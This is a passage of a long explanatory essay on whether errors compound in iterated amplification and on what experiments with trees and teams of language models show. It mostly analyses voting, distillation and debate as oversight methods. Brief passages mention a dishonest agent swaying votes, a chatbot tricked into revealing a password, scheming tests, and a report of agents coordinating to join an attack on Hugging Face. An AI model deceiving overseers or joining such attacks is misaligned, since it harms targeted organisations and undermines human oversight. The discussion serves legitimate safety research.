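An undistilled tree gives the same total. With four levels and a branching factor of ten, it has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 workers, and if each errs 0.01% of the time, the expected number of errors is 0.1111. Distillation trains a model to give such a tree's answer in a single call, but the model may learn the tree's mistakes along with its abilities. Rerunning the tree will probably eliminate a random error, but a mistake the model has learned can recur whenever anyone asks a similar question.

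The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the person never catches a wrong answer from below. If only a fraction *q* of wrong answers get past the person, *b*·*q* replaces *b*, and errors stop growing when *b*·*q* is less than 1. With ten calls, the person has to catch more than 90% of wrong answers. If 5% get through, the error rate settles at 0.02%. Whether review can stop errors from building up therefore depends largely on whether people can judge work they did not do, which Wentworth doubts.

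Williamson's control loss also compounds from level to level, but it concerns messages passing through a firm whose staff stay much the same. Iterated amplification replaces the staff in every round with a compressed copy of the whole organization. It is as if a ministry trained one recruit to give, in a single reply, the answer all its departments would reach after weeks of work, then put a copy of that recruit at every desk. No human institution does this. When a clerk retires, the ministry hires someone who learned the trade elsewhere and has not absorbed all of the ministry's mistakes. Evidence from organizations is therefore a much better guide to errors within a tree than to errors carried from one round to the next.

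### Reliability amplification

In October 2016, Christiano proposed reliability amplification to address this problem. It combines several copies of an unreliable agent into a more reliable one. He thought iterated amplification by imitation would need something like this, because reliability would otherwise fall in every round.

He assumes that each agent behaves as it should with probability 1 − ε and acts as an adversary with probability ε. Three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each agent then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the group takes the one with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

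If all three agents are sound, so is the result. The probability that two or more are bad is only about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε = 1%. A single bad agent is the important case because its probability is about 3ε. If the group then chose at random, it would pick the bad proposal a third of the time and fail about as often as one agent alone. To do better, the two sound agents have to recognize each other's proposals, or good proposals in general, more often than chance. If they let the bad proposal win a fifth of the time, the failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.62%, and repeating the procedure could lower it further. If they always spot the bad proposal, the rate falls to about 0.03%, so in the best case an error rate of ε becomes one of order ε².

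Engineers make computers reliable by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. Christiano gives three reasons why his scheme is harder to make reliable.

The copies may have to agree on an answer, because many questions have more than one good one. Suppose an agent chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. Three copies will probably give three different answers, and if the copies with good answers cannot agree on one, the failure rate stays at 1%. A series of decisions is even harder. If three architects have different houses in mind and the group votes to lay one architect's foundations, the other two may not know how to continue. The group then depends on that architect alone, unless all three can agree on a plan that any of them could carry out.

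The agents also need roughly equal abilities. Suppose two honest agents and a much more capable dishonest one vote on proposals. The honest agents may reject the dishonest agent's crudest proposals, but when they split over their own, it can cast the deciding vote for the one with a flaw neither of them has noticed.

Finally, using discussion to make the group more reliable can make it less capable, because discussion takes time. An agent with fifteen minutes who spends ten criticizing other proposals has five left to come up with its own.

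Christiano expressed this trade-off as a condition. Let *R* be the factor by which one step of reliability amplification cuts the failure rate, and Δ the capability that step costs. Let *R*′ be the factor by which one step of capability amplification (ordinary amplification, which combines many calls) raises the failure rate, and Δ′ the capability it adds. Some mixture of the two kinds of step can improve both qualities if

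Δ′/log(*R*′) > Δ/log(*R*).

Each side of the condition compares a change in capability with a change in reliability. It uses logarithms because failure rates multiply from step to step, while capability gains add. Suppose capability amplification adds 3 units of capability and makes failures 10 times as common, while reliability amplification removes 1 unit and cuts failures by a factor of 4. One capability step and two reliability steps together add 1 unit and cut failures by a factor of 1.6. If a reliability step cut failures by a factor of only 1.5, offsetting the failures added by one capability step would take six reliability steps, which would remove more capability than that step had added. Christiano considered the condition plausible but far from certain, and he also needed the combined procedure to be efficient enough to use in training. Nobody has measured the four quantities for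 a real system.

Reinforcement learning gives some of this protection without voting. Suppose an evaluator should give a terrible action a score of 0 but mistakenly gives it 1 in a random 1% of cases. The action's average score is 0.01, so a model trained to score well will still avoid it. This depends on the mistakes being random. If the evaluator always gives one particular terrible action a score of 1, training will teach the model to take it.

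Richard Möhn wanted to find out whether iterated amplification needs explicit reliability amplification in practice. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he described a plan to convert Christiano and colleagues' 2018 system to reinforcement learning, deliberately make its overseer fail, and see how this affected the overall failure rate. Christiano funded the work, with continued support depending on progress.

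Möhn's first experiments kept the original supervised learning and used a tiny model on easy tasks. In one encouraging result, the trained model became more reliable than the overseer it learned from. This can happen if the overseer's mistakes are scattered, because a model trained on nine right answers for every random wrong one can learn the right answer and ignore the rest. Distillation can then remove errors as well as add them. Möhn reported that his other results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of his own mistakes. He left alignment research in 2020 without finishing the study, so his question is still open for harder tasks and for reinforcement learning.

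### When copies make the same mistake

Voting removes mistakes that only one copy makes, but not mistakes that all the copies make. The following model illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose the trainers produce each answer with three separate runs of the amplified system and take the majority result. Each run fails with probability *b*·*e*. A fraction *s* of the errors is common to all three runs, and the rest are independent. A shared error always survives the vote, and the independent ones survive only if at least two runs fail together. Adding the new distillation error gives approximately

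*e*′ ≈ *d* + *b*·*s*·*e* + 3*b*²(1 − *s*)²*e*².

While *e* is small, the last term hardly matters, and each round multiplies the existing errors by about *b*·*s*. With *b* = 10, voting can therefore stop the growth only if *s* is under 10%. (With *d* = 0.01%, the last term lowers the limit to about 7%.)

| Round | No voting | Voting, *s* = 5% | Voting, *s* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
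| 2 | 0.11% | 0.015% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0.018% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 11% | 0.020% | 0.43% |
| 5 | over 100% | 0.021% | 1.6% |
| 6 | – | 0.022% | 8.5% |

When 5% of errors are shared, the error rate settles near 0.02%. When 30% are shared, voting delays the buildup of errors by about two rounds and triples the work. More voters would not help much, since they reduce only the last term. The value of *s* for copies of one model is unknown. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, which gives little reason to expect *s* to be under 10%, although they measured something slightly different.

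Organizations rely on second opinions, audits and appeals, which work because the reviewer differs from the person under review. A patient who doubts a diagnosis goes to another doctor, who may have trained elsewhere and seen different cases. Companies hire outside auditors, and appeals go to judges who did not hear the original case. These reviewers still share some errors, since doctors read the same textbooks and judges went to similar law schools, but an appeal court made up of three exact copies of the original judge would be of little use. A trainer who seeks a second opinion by asking the same model twice likewise loses most of the benefit.

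HCH has no distillation error, so errors don't build up from round to round. But Hugh's copies share his blind spots, so *s* is high for the mistakes he cannot recognize even when someone points them out. Unlimited checking will mostly correct his slips and leave those mistakes in place.

Reviewers who only approve or reject an answer have an easier task than voters, because they don't have to produce the answer or agree on one of many good ones. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a scheme in which identical model calls each approve or reject an answer. If too few approve, the system discards the answer and generates another. They tried it on a maths problem where the model gave in 62 times out of 100 to a user insisting on a wrong answer, and on a customer-service chatbot that an attacker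 could trick into revealing a password 11 times out of 50.

With six checkers, the share of bad answers fell to 15.6% on the maths problem and 3.2% on the password. Watts and Sokol also calculated that failures should fall exponentially as spending on checkers rises. By their simpler estimate, reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion on the maths problem would cost about 50 times as much as an unchecked answer. A more careful estimate put it at 109 times as much.

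The estimates differ because the simpler one assumes that all bad answers are equally easy to catch. Suppose checkers always reject one half of the bad answers and approve the other half 40% of the time. The average approval rate is 20%, so by the simpler estimate a bad answer will win approval from all six checkers only 0.0064% of the time. The true figure is about 0.2%, or 32 times as high, and it comes entirely from the half that checkers sometimes approve. In the password test, the simpler estimate was 2.2% failures and the careful one was 4.2%. The actual figure was between them.

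Even the careful estimate depends on at least one good answer winning approval more often than every bad one. If some bad answer appeals to the checkers more than any good answer, raising the threshold removes the good answers first and leaves mainly the bad one. Watts and Sokol accept that nobody can rule this out when there are so many possible answers. They also extrapolated their one-in-a-trillion figures from 50 to 100 sampled answers, and tested only one prompt for each task.

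Training may make such answers more common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers plans to have AI agents do alignment research, with each generation helping to judge whether the next is safe. A model trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes its reviewers notice, so its remaining mistakes will mostly be ones they miss. Some will be mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent testing whether another model is scheming gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to that model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a human reviewer may not check for it.

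Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research is full of errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous ether, a substance supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. Science usually recovers from such errors because people build on false results and find that they don't work. This form of review is slow and takes a lot of resources, but reviewers don't have to be clever enough to see the mistake in advance. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this kind of recovery, because the failure that exposes a wrong safety assessment may be the release of a dangerous system. This is an argument about future systems rather than a measurement, and it applies less to iterated amplification where trainers can safely try out an answer and see whether it works.

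### A million steps without an error

Voting among copies of one model can work extremely well under the right conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called MAKER and tests it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

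MAKER gives every move to a fresh call, which receives the current position, the previous move and a general strategy for the puzzle. The call returns the next move and the position that results. The system keeps making calls for the same step until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then hands the new position to the next step. If each call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), an answer that needs a lead of *k* votes is right with probability

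1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 99.9% and a lead of three votes (*k* = 3), a step fails about once in a billion times, so the chance of any failure in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. With a lead of two votes, the system would finish without error only about 35% of the time. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method stays practical for very long tasks.

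Small steps are essential. If each call had to return 100 moves and got each move right 99% of the time, only 37% of the answers would be entirely correct, and the system would need many more calls to collect enough matching votes. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of running the system rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from calls where the reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding them helped mainly by reducing shared errors. When the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes on a step were both wrong much more often than independent errors would explain. Most steps needed only three votes, but one took 18 rounds for no apparent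 reason.

That step shows where the method could fail, because voting amplifies whatever answer the model tends to give. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong one has 60%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of the right answer to 23%. One commenter made the same objection to reliability amplification, arguing that combining copies makes failure more likely on any question where the agent is already likely to fail. MAKER succeeded because the model wasn't likely to fail on any of its million steps.

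Few of the questions people want to ask HCH resemble these steps. Each step has exactly one right answer, so MAKER can count votes by exact match. Three good answers to "What should this city's transit plan do first?" might all be different. The researchers could also compute the right move for every position, which they could not do for a transit plan. They used those moves to measure error rates on a sample, choose the model and the size of the lead accordingly, and confirm that the solution was correct.

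MAKER also did not have to work out how to divide the problem, because every prompt included the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues did this to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. They report promising early results from a version that divides problems itself, in which calls vote on how to split the multiplication of large numbers. But multiplication also has a right answer, and Wentworth's doubt concerns open problems that nobody yet knows how to divide. The experiment is strong evidence that duplication can control errors within one long computation when the steps are small and checkable. It did not test whether errors build up from one training round to the next, because no model was trained on MAKER's output.

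### When one mistake leads to another

MAKER's designers could treat each step separately because the next step needs only a correct position. In many tasks, a mistake also makes the next step harder. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions, were studying this problem long before language models.

Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. It copies her well on the road, but one small error takes it onto the verge. She never drove there, so the recordings don't show how to get back, and the program makes another error. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learner with an error rate of ε in the situations the expert encounters may make as many as *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps. With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the learner would average 0.1 mistakes per run if no mistake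 led to another. If the first mistake ruined every later step, the average would be about 5, which is within the bound of 10.

The usual remedy is to let the learner make its own mistakes while an expert corrects them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed an algorithm called DAgger, in which the program drives and the expert records what she would have done in each situation. The trainers add these corrections to the data and retrain the program. The extra loss then grows roughly as *u*·*T*·ε, where *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If she can always recover with a loss of 2, the extra loss over 100 steps is about 0.2, plus a constant. If a single mistake puts the car in a river, *u* is as large as *T* and the method gains nothing.

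Iterated amplification resembles DAgger in that the person works with the current model's answers, including its bad ones, so the training data can show how a sensible person responds to a bad answer. But DAgger's expert stays the same throughout, whereas the expert in iterated amplification is a person who can call the previous model many times, so the corrections get worse if that model does.

The quadratic bound now looks less inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a learner trained only on recordings of an expert can do much better if trainers score it by the probability it gave to the expert's actual choices, which is also the standard way to train language models. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and one learner handles every step, the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task, so doubling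 the length doubles the loss, whereas the older bound would quadruple it. If the total at stake does not grow with length, the loss need not grow either. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with this, and those with text generation mostly did.

The improvement requires that the learner be able to represent the expert exactly. Iterated amplification makes this condition hard to meet by design, since one call has to reproduce what a person and many calls worked out together. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines learners that cannot represent the expert. In the worst case, a model trained to predict each next word can do worse than the best available imitation by a factor that grows with the length of the text, and any efficient method is unlikely to do much better. It is an open question whether the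 trainers could avoid this by consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does.

In all these results, *T* counts the steps in one task, such as the words in an answer or the successive calls in a tree, not training rounds. The bounds describe worst cases, so they do not predict how often a real tree would go off course. An organization may suffer less from this problem because people notice that something odd has happened and ask for help. Hugh would probably notice too, but a learned worker will do so only if it has been trained to.

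### Will the rounds settle on the right answers?

Even exact copying might not lead to the right HCH, because the definition of HCH may have more than one solution, or fixed point. cousin_it asked Christiano whether an approximation would lead to the right one. One of cousin_it's examples of a wrong solution was an HCH convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Each copy hears this from the copy below, believes it and repeats it.

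Whether errors build up can depend on how much weight Hugh gives the machine's answer. Suppose he has to estimate how many days a repair will take, and on reflection he would say 20. If he averages his own estimate with the machine's, an error of four days in the machine's answer becomes two days in his, and then one day in the next round. Even if distillation adds a new error of a day every round, the total settles at no more than two days. But if Hugh just repeats the machine's answer, nothing corrects it. Without new errors, the model keeps whatever estimate it started with, and any new errors accumulate without limit.

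Organizations have the same problem with circular answers when two departments cite each other's figures and nobody has measured anything. Someone may eventually visit the site and count. HCH can't check its answers this way, so Hugh has to prevent circular answers by asking only questions that are smaller than the one he received. If he does this consistently, there is only one fixed point, and exact copying reaches it one level at a time, starting with the questions he can answer unaided.

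Even a single correct fixed point may be unstable. If *d* is zero in *e*′ = *d* + *b*·*e*, a perfect copy of HCH stays perfect, but with ten calls a small error could grow tenfold each round. Showing that HCH gives good answers would therefore not show that training can reach HCH or stay near it.

### Errors that training never visits

Trainers can correct only the mistakes they find. If each worker asks ten subquestions, the sixth level below the top contains a million questions. A training process that samples a thousand of them at random has a 0.1% chance of finding one particular mistake, even if that mistake would change the answer at the top.

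Debate is a training method in which two models defend rival answers before a human judge. An early argument for it was that it could find such mistakes. The judge follows only one path down the tree, and at each level the opponent of a wrong answer can point to the subquestion that contains the mistake. The opponent therefore needs only six choices to reach a mistake that random sampling would almost certainly miss. In amplification by reinforcement learning, a person may also compare two answers with the help of subquestions, but the models answering those subquestions try to give the best answer to each. Debaters try to win the main argument, so they have a reason to look for the weak point.

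Appeals work in much the same way. The losing side studies the record and tells the court which ruling it thinks was wrong, so the court does not have to hear the whole case again. This depends on a conflict of interest, which a tree of cooperative copies was supposed to remove. Debate deliberately restores that conflict where it helps to expose errors.

Debate helps only if the opponent knows where the mistake is. If both debaters are copies of one model and share a misconception, neither will raise it. Bowkis and colleagues describe another way debate can fail, in which no single step is wrong. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and none of them works when it is false, all five will miss the fault in at least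 5% of cases. Each test report may still be accurate, so an opponent who checks them one by one may find nothing to object to. The mistake is treating the five reports as independent evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues do not think existing forms of debate handle this well.

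## What have experiments with trees and teams of models shown?

The inventors of iterated amplification first tested it on puzzles whose answers a computer could check. Later researchers have tried larger, messier tasks, but most left out part of the method.

### The 2018 puzzles

Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model received a rule giving the next position for each of 64 positions on a board, and had to find where a counter would land after up to 63 moves. In another, it had to find the distance between two points in a network. The other three involved following a long chain of definitions, adding up values of a function, and working out which of several trees a point belonged to.

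A short script replaced the person. To find the counter's position after 13 moves, the script called the model once for the position after six moves and again for the position six moves later, then looked up the last move in the rule. The model then learned to give the position after 13 moves in a single call. It had learned to give the position after six moves in the same way, from calls about three moves.

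A second model, trained to imitate the script, did most of the dividing. The puzzles started at size 8 and grew, up to size 64, whenever the model that answered them could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models directly on correct answers. Iterated amplification solved the puzzles without being given any correct answers. It needed at most modestly more training steps than direct training, and about twice as much computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification used the script between 6,000 and 24,000 times for each kind of puzzle, because learning how to divide a question is easier than learning to answer it.

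Errors passed from easy questions to hard ones. The model was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it copied. The amplified system was a little less accurate on each set of questions than the model was on the next easier set, because it needed several correct answers at once. But the errors stayed under control, probably because the model could learn these rules almost exactly and kept practising easy questions while it learned hard ones.

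This is encouraging evidence that the loop can be stable, but the script avoided nearly everything that makes organizing difficult. It always had a correct way to divide the question, it used a fixed code that could not be misunderstood, and it could reject some answers that were inconsistent with each other. The model had access to the whole puzzle on every call, whereas a worker in HCH sees only a piece. An experiment with a perfect script therefore cannot test Wentworth's doubts about how well people divide open problems.

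### Summarizing books

Christiano also co-authored the paper on the next large experiment, which involved real people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) divided each book into about 200 passages and had a version of GPT-3 summarize each one. The model then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until there was a single summary of the book. A typical book had about 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the final summary was limited to 384.

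People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate and chose between pairs of its summaries. They judged each summary only against the text it was made from, either a passage or a set of lower-level summaries, so they did not have to read the book. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 40 popular books published in 2020, which two people read in full. On a scale from 1 to 7, more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and more than 15% scored a 5. Some human summaries scored the same, but the model's were significantly worse on average. In one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, two of the eight sentences were about a woman called Laura who had breast cancer, and none mentioned his election.

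The summaries of whole books got lower ratings than any of the individual tasks in the tree. Each call could do its own task fairly well while the summaries got worse at higher levels of the tree, much as stories did in Bartlett's chains of retellings. The method of judging contributed to this, because if a lower summary said that a character had died when she had only fainted, the next summary would get full marks for repeating the error. Wu and colleagues thought letting people and models consult the original text might have helped, but their model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

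Missing context caused mistakes too. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand for a dance, but the model saw only a short passage and reported a marriage proposal. Ought's judges made the same kind of mistake when they read short quotations from film reviews. Wu and colleagues also worried that chapter summaries may omit details that are minor individually but together build a theme, such as growing resentment between two characters.

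The system had another problem that is less familiar in firms, where an editor normally needs no retraining to read her reporters' work when their writing improves. Every change to the model altered the summaries that reached the upper levels, so the model had to work there from text unlike the text in its training. Further training at the bottom still generally improved the summaries one level up. But training on the whole tree did no better than training on its first small branch, and the last version of the largest model was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suggested possible reasons but left a thorough investigation for later.

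### Models that divide their own tasks

The experiment with books divided them by a fixed rule, so it could not show how well a model chooses its own divisions. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model choose. Their system stores a long text outside the model and shows the model only the text's length, a short extract and instructions for reaching the rest. The model then writes code to search the text, divide it and send pieces to further model calls. This lets it pass on material it has not read, which is why Christiano wanted pointers.

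At recursion depth 0, the model can run code but cannot call other models. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths the models it calls can call others. The scores below come from two tests, one of finding pairs of entries that meet some condition and one of answering questions about collections of computer code.

| | GPT-5, pairs | GPT-5, code | Qwen3-Coder, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, code |
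|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 24 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Depth 0 | 43.9 | 58 | 17.3 | 66 |
| Depth 1 | 58.0 | 62 | 23.1 | 56 |
| Depth 2 | 65.5 | 66 | 19.0 | 54 |
| Depth 3 | 76.0 | 58 | 21.1 | 44 |

On the pairs test, GPT-5 alone got almost nothing right even though the whole text fitted into its context window, and each further level of calls raised the score. The tree clearly did what one call could not. However, more than half of the improvement came at depth 0, so much of it was due to handling the text with code. To save money, the calls below GPT-5 went to GPT-5-mini, which made the arrangement closer to a senior employee with junior assistants than to a tree of copies.

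Extra levels hurt Qwen3-Coder on the code questions. Zhang and colleagues explain that this model often made syntax errors, such as leaving out a bracket, and that letting the lower calls write code too gave it more chances to make them. Its average score over four tests fell only slightly, from about 43 at depth 0 to 41 at depth 3, because it did much better with extra levels on a web-research test.

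The most informative result for the dispute between Wentworth and Shah comes from a set of long reasoning problems. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% when it could divide them up, but its score fell from 26% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11% in computer science. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6%, and the model did better in every subject than it had alone. Bad division therefore probably caused most of the loss, as Wentworth would expect, and advice prepared in advance made up for it, as Shah would expect. However, the hints came from people who already knew how to divide such problems, and nobody knows that for an unsolved problem.

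*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) analyses models with a stricter kind of recursion, in which each call receives only its own subproblem and returns only its answer to the call above. This is closer to what a worker in HCH sees.

### Teams of agents

Developers also build teams of agents, which are models that can take actions such as running code or searching the web. They usually give each agent a role and have the agents exchange messages. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures in seven such systems. Expert readers read records of the agents' conversations and listed 14 kinds of failure. They agreed closely on how to apply the list, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The full collection has 1,642 records.

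The failures fall into three groups:

- Faults in the design of the system made up about 44%. Agents ignored the task description, repeated steps they had finished, lost track of the conversation or did not know when to stop.
- Failures between agents made up about 32%. Agents did not ask when something was unclear, ignored what others told them or drifted away from the task.
- Faults in checking made up about 24%. Agents stopped too early, or checked the result badly or not at all.

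Cemri and colleagues call the second group "inter-agent misalignment", but the agents were all working on the same task and had no salaries or promotions at stake. They still left questions unasked and work unchecked, so these failures can happen without conflicting interests.

To explain these failures, Cemri and colleagues use an idea from the study of organizations, that a group of able people can still fail badly if its structure is poor. The field has also studied high-reliability organizations, such as air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Two of their features are a strict hierarchy of roles and a habit of deferring to whoever knows most. An agent violates the hierarchy when it takes over another agent's role, and it fails to defer when it guesses although it could ask a better-informed agent.

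The comparison is reasonable, but the designers built in part of the resemblance. ChatDev, one of the seven systems, imitates a software company, with agents playing the chief executive, the programmer and the tester. Such a system may well inherit a company's faults along with its structure. Structure does matter, because changing a system's roles and checks brought gains of 9.4% and 15.6% without a better model. The exact shares of each failure are probably out of date, since most of the records come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

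Some of the failures on the list are rare among human employees, such as restarting a conversation from the beginning or repeating a finished job without noticing. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations depend on agents sharing one process, and do not arise when each agent keeps its own record. They should therefore matter less in a tree, where each call starts afresh. Agents delegate work and then ignore the result whether they share a process or keep separate records. Some new failures appear when the agents also work for different people, for example when nobody discovers that another agent has a useful ability.

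Formatting errors can also make a team of models fail. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, in which a model must first list, in a set format, the agents it wants to recruit. If the list is badly formatted, the team may never produce an answer, whereas a human manager would still be able to read it. Such errors accounted for 22% to 57% of AgentVerse's failures, depending on the test. The researchers chose an unusually bad case and a fairly small model, so these figures are not typical.

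Agents can also fail in ways familiar from social psychology. In one case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents who criticized one another's forecasts talked a correct minority out of its view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. When the agents had to reach a consensus, they settled near the midpoint. The first case looks more like conformity than the measurements of shared errors do, because the agents changed their view after hearing from others. But these are single cases, and a different set of questions might produce others.

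Some agents have organized themselves without anyone designing a team. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents found ways to communicate, divided up work and delegated it to one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched agents on several different models, so this observation was not a test of copies of one model.

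### When does a team beat one agent?

A list of a team's failures does not show whether one agent alone would have done better. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams directly. They tested up to nine models on six kinds of task, alone and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations. They gave a single agent more steps than each team member, so that it had about as much computation as the whole team.

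In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final call joined their results without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator handed out work and reviewed it. In a decentralized team, the agents discussed the task. A hybrid team had both a coordinator and discussion between agents.

Teams did best at financial analysis, where single agents scored 34.9% on average and centralized teams 63.1%, a relative improvement of about 81%. Even independent teams improved on single agents by 57%, because the agents could look through the many sources in parallel.

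By contrast, teams did worse than single agents at planning in a version of the game Minecraft. Single agents scored 56.8%, the best kind of team 34.6%, and independent teams 17%. One task was to make a wall out of a stone called diorite. A single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and made the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, though looking it up took no time, another check supplies that every agent could already see, and a third make the wall. Human organizations have the same problem when three departments handle a job for one person, but here it arose without anyone trying to protect a department.

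Results on the other four tasks were mixed. Decentralized teams did 9% better than single agents at finding information on the web, while independent teams did 35% worse. All four kinds of team did slightly worse at fixing software. Each score for software and command-line tasks comes from only 20 problems, so small differences there may be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If the same were true of iterated amplification, training could stall once the model became good at a task, because it would learn nothing from a team that did worse. However, the trainers could move on to harder questions, where one call still often failed, or give the team more computation than the single model. Christiano and colleagues require only that several copies do somewhat better than one,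 however inefficiently. Kim and colleagues held total computation fixed, so messages between agents used computation that could have gone into the task. Their study is therefore a good guide to training with limited computation, but a poor one to HCH, which has no such limit.

Structure also affected how errors spread. The most striking figures are that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, but these are not ratios of wrong answers. They estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. By the plainer measure,

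error ratio = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks one agent fails,

the figures were only about 1.1 to 1.3. If one agent fails 40% of its tasks, a ratio of 1.2 means that the team fails 48%. Both measures favour teams in which someone checks the work before combining it, which is also ordinary advice for managers. Independent teams were a weak form of duplication, since nobody compared the answers or took a vote, as MAKER did at every step.

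A statistical model based on features of the team and the task picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations the researchers had set aside, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

Adding agents to a team can also make more work for each of them. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents worked on web-development tasks. The amount of text each agent processed fell until a team had about eight agents and then rose, while the team's total kept rising. This fits Fred Brooks's argument in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because larger teams have to spend more effort communicating. But the study's result for teams of eight is about text used per agent, and doesn't show that they built the best websites.

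### What would test the full loop?

Most of these systems test amplification with ready-made instruction-following models. They don't train a new model on the combined answers, so errors cannot pass from one training round to the next.

| Study | Who divides the task? | Does a model learn from the combined answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | A script | Yes, continuously |
| Wu and colleagues | A fixed rule | No, it learns from people's summaries and choices at each level |
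| Cemri and colleagues | Designers and agents | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Designers and agents | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model | Once, in a side experiment |

In their side experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 records of a much larger model dividing up long texts. The small model's scores improved by a median of 28% on four tests in other subjects, which suggests that a model can learn the skill of delegating. But there was only one round of training, and the larger model did the dividing in the training examples.

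Wu and colleagues considered training one model to summarize a whole book in a single call, but their models could not take in nearly enough text. That obstacle is largely gone, since GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens, about twice the length of the books in their experiment. Trainers could now use books to test the loop.

They might start with a model that answers questions reliably about one page but poorly about anything longer. In the first round, a tree of calls to this model would answer questions about a chapter, with each call at the bottom reading one page. A second model would then learn to give the same answers after reading the whole chapter in one call. In the second round, copies of the second model would each read a chapter and together answer questions about the book, and a third model would learn from those answers. People would choose how to divide the questions, because using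 a script would again leave Wentworth's doubt untested.

After each round, readers who knew the whole book would grade a sample of answers. They would record how many errors distillation had added, how many wrong answers to subquestions the call combining them had failed to catch, and how often repeated runs made the same mistake. These quantities determine whether errors die out or build up, and nobody has measured them together for a realistic task.

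The study would also need two comparisons. One is an undistilled tree that uses the first model throughout. Any fault that appears only in the trained models must come from distillation. The other is a tree of people who divide the same questions in the same way and see the same pages. If the people also mistake an invitation to dance for a proposal of marriage, the way the questions were divided is at fault, and experience with human organizations is a good guide to the problem. If only the model makes the mistake, or if the mistake spreads to questions about other books after another round of training, managers will have little relevant experience.
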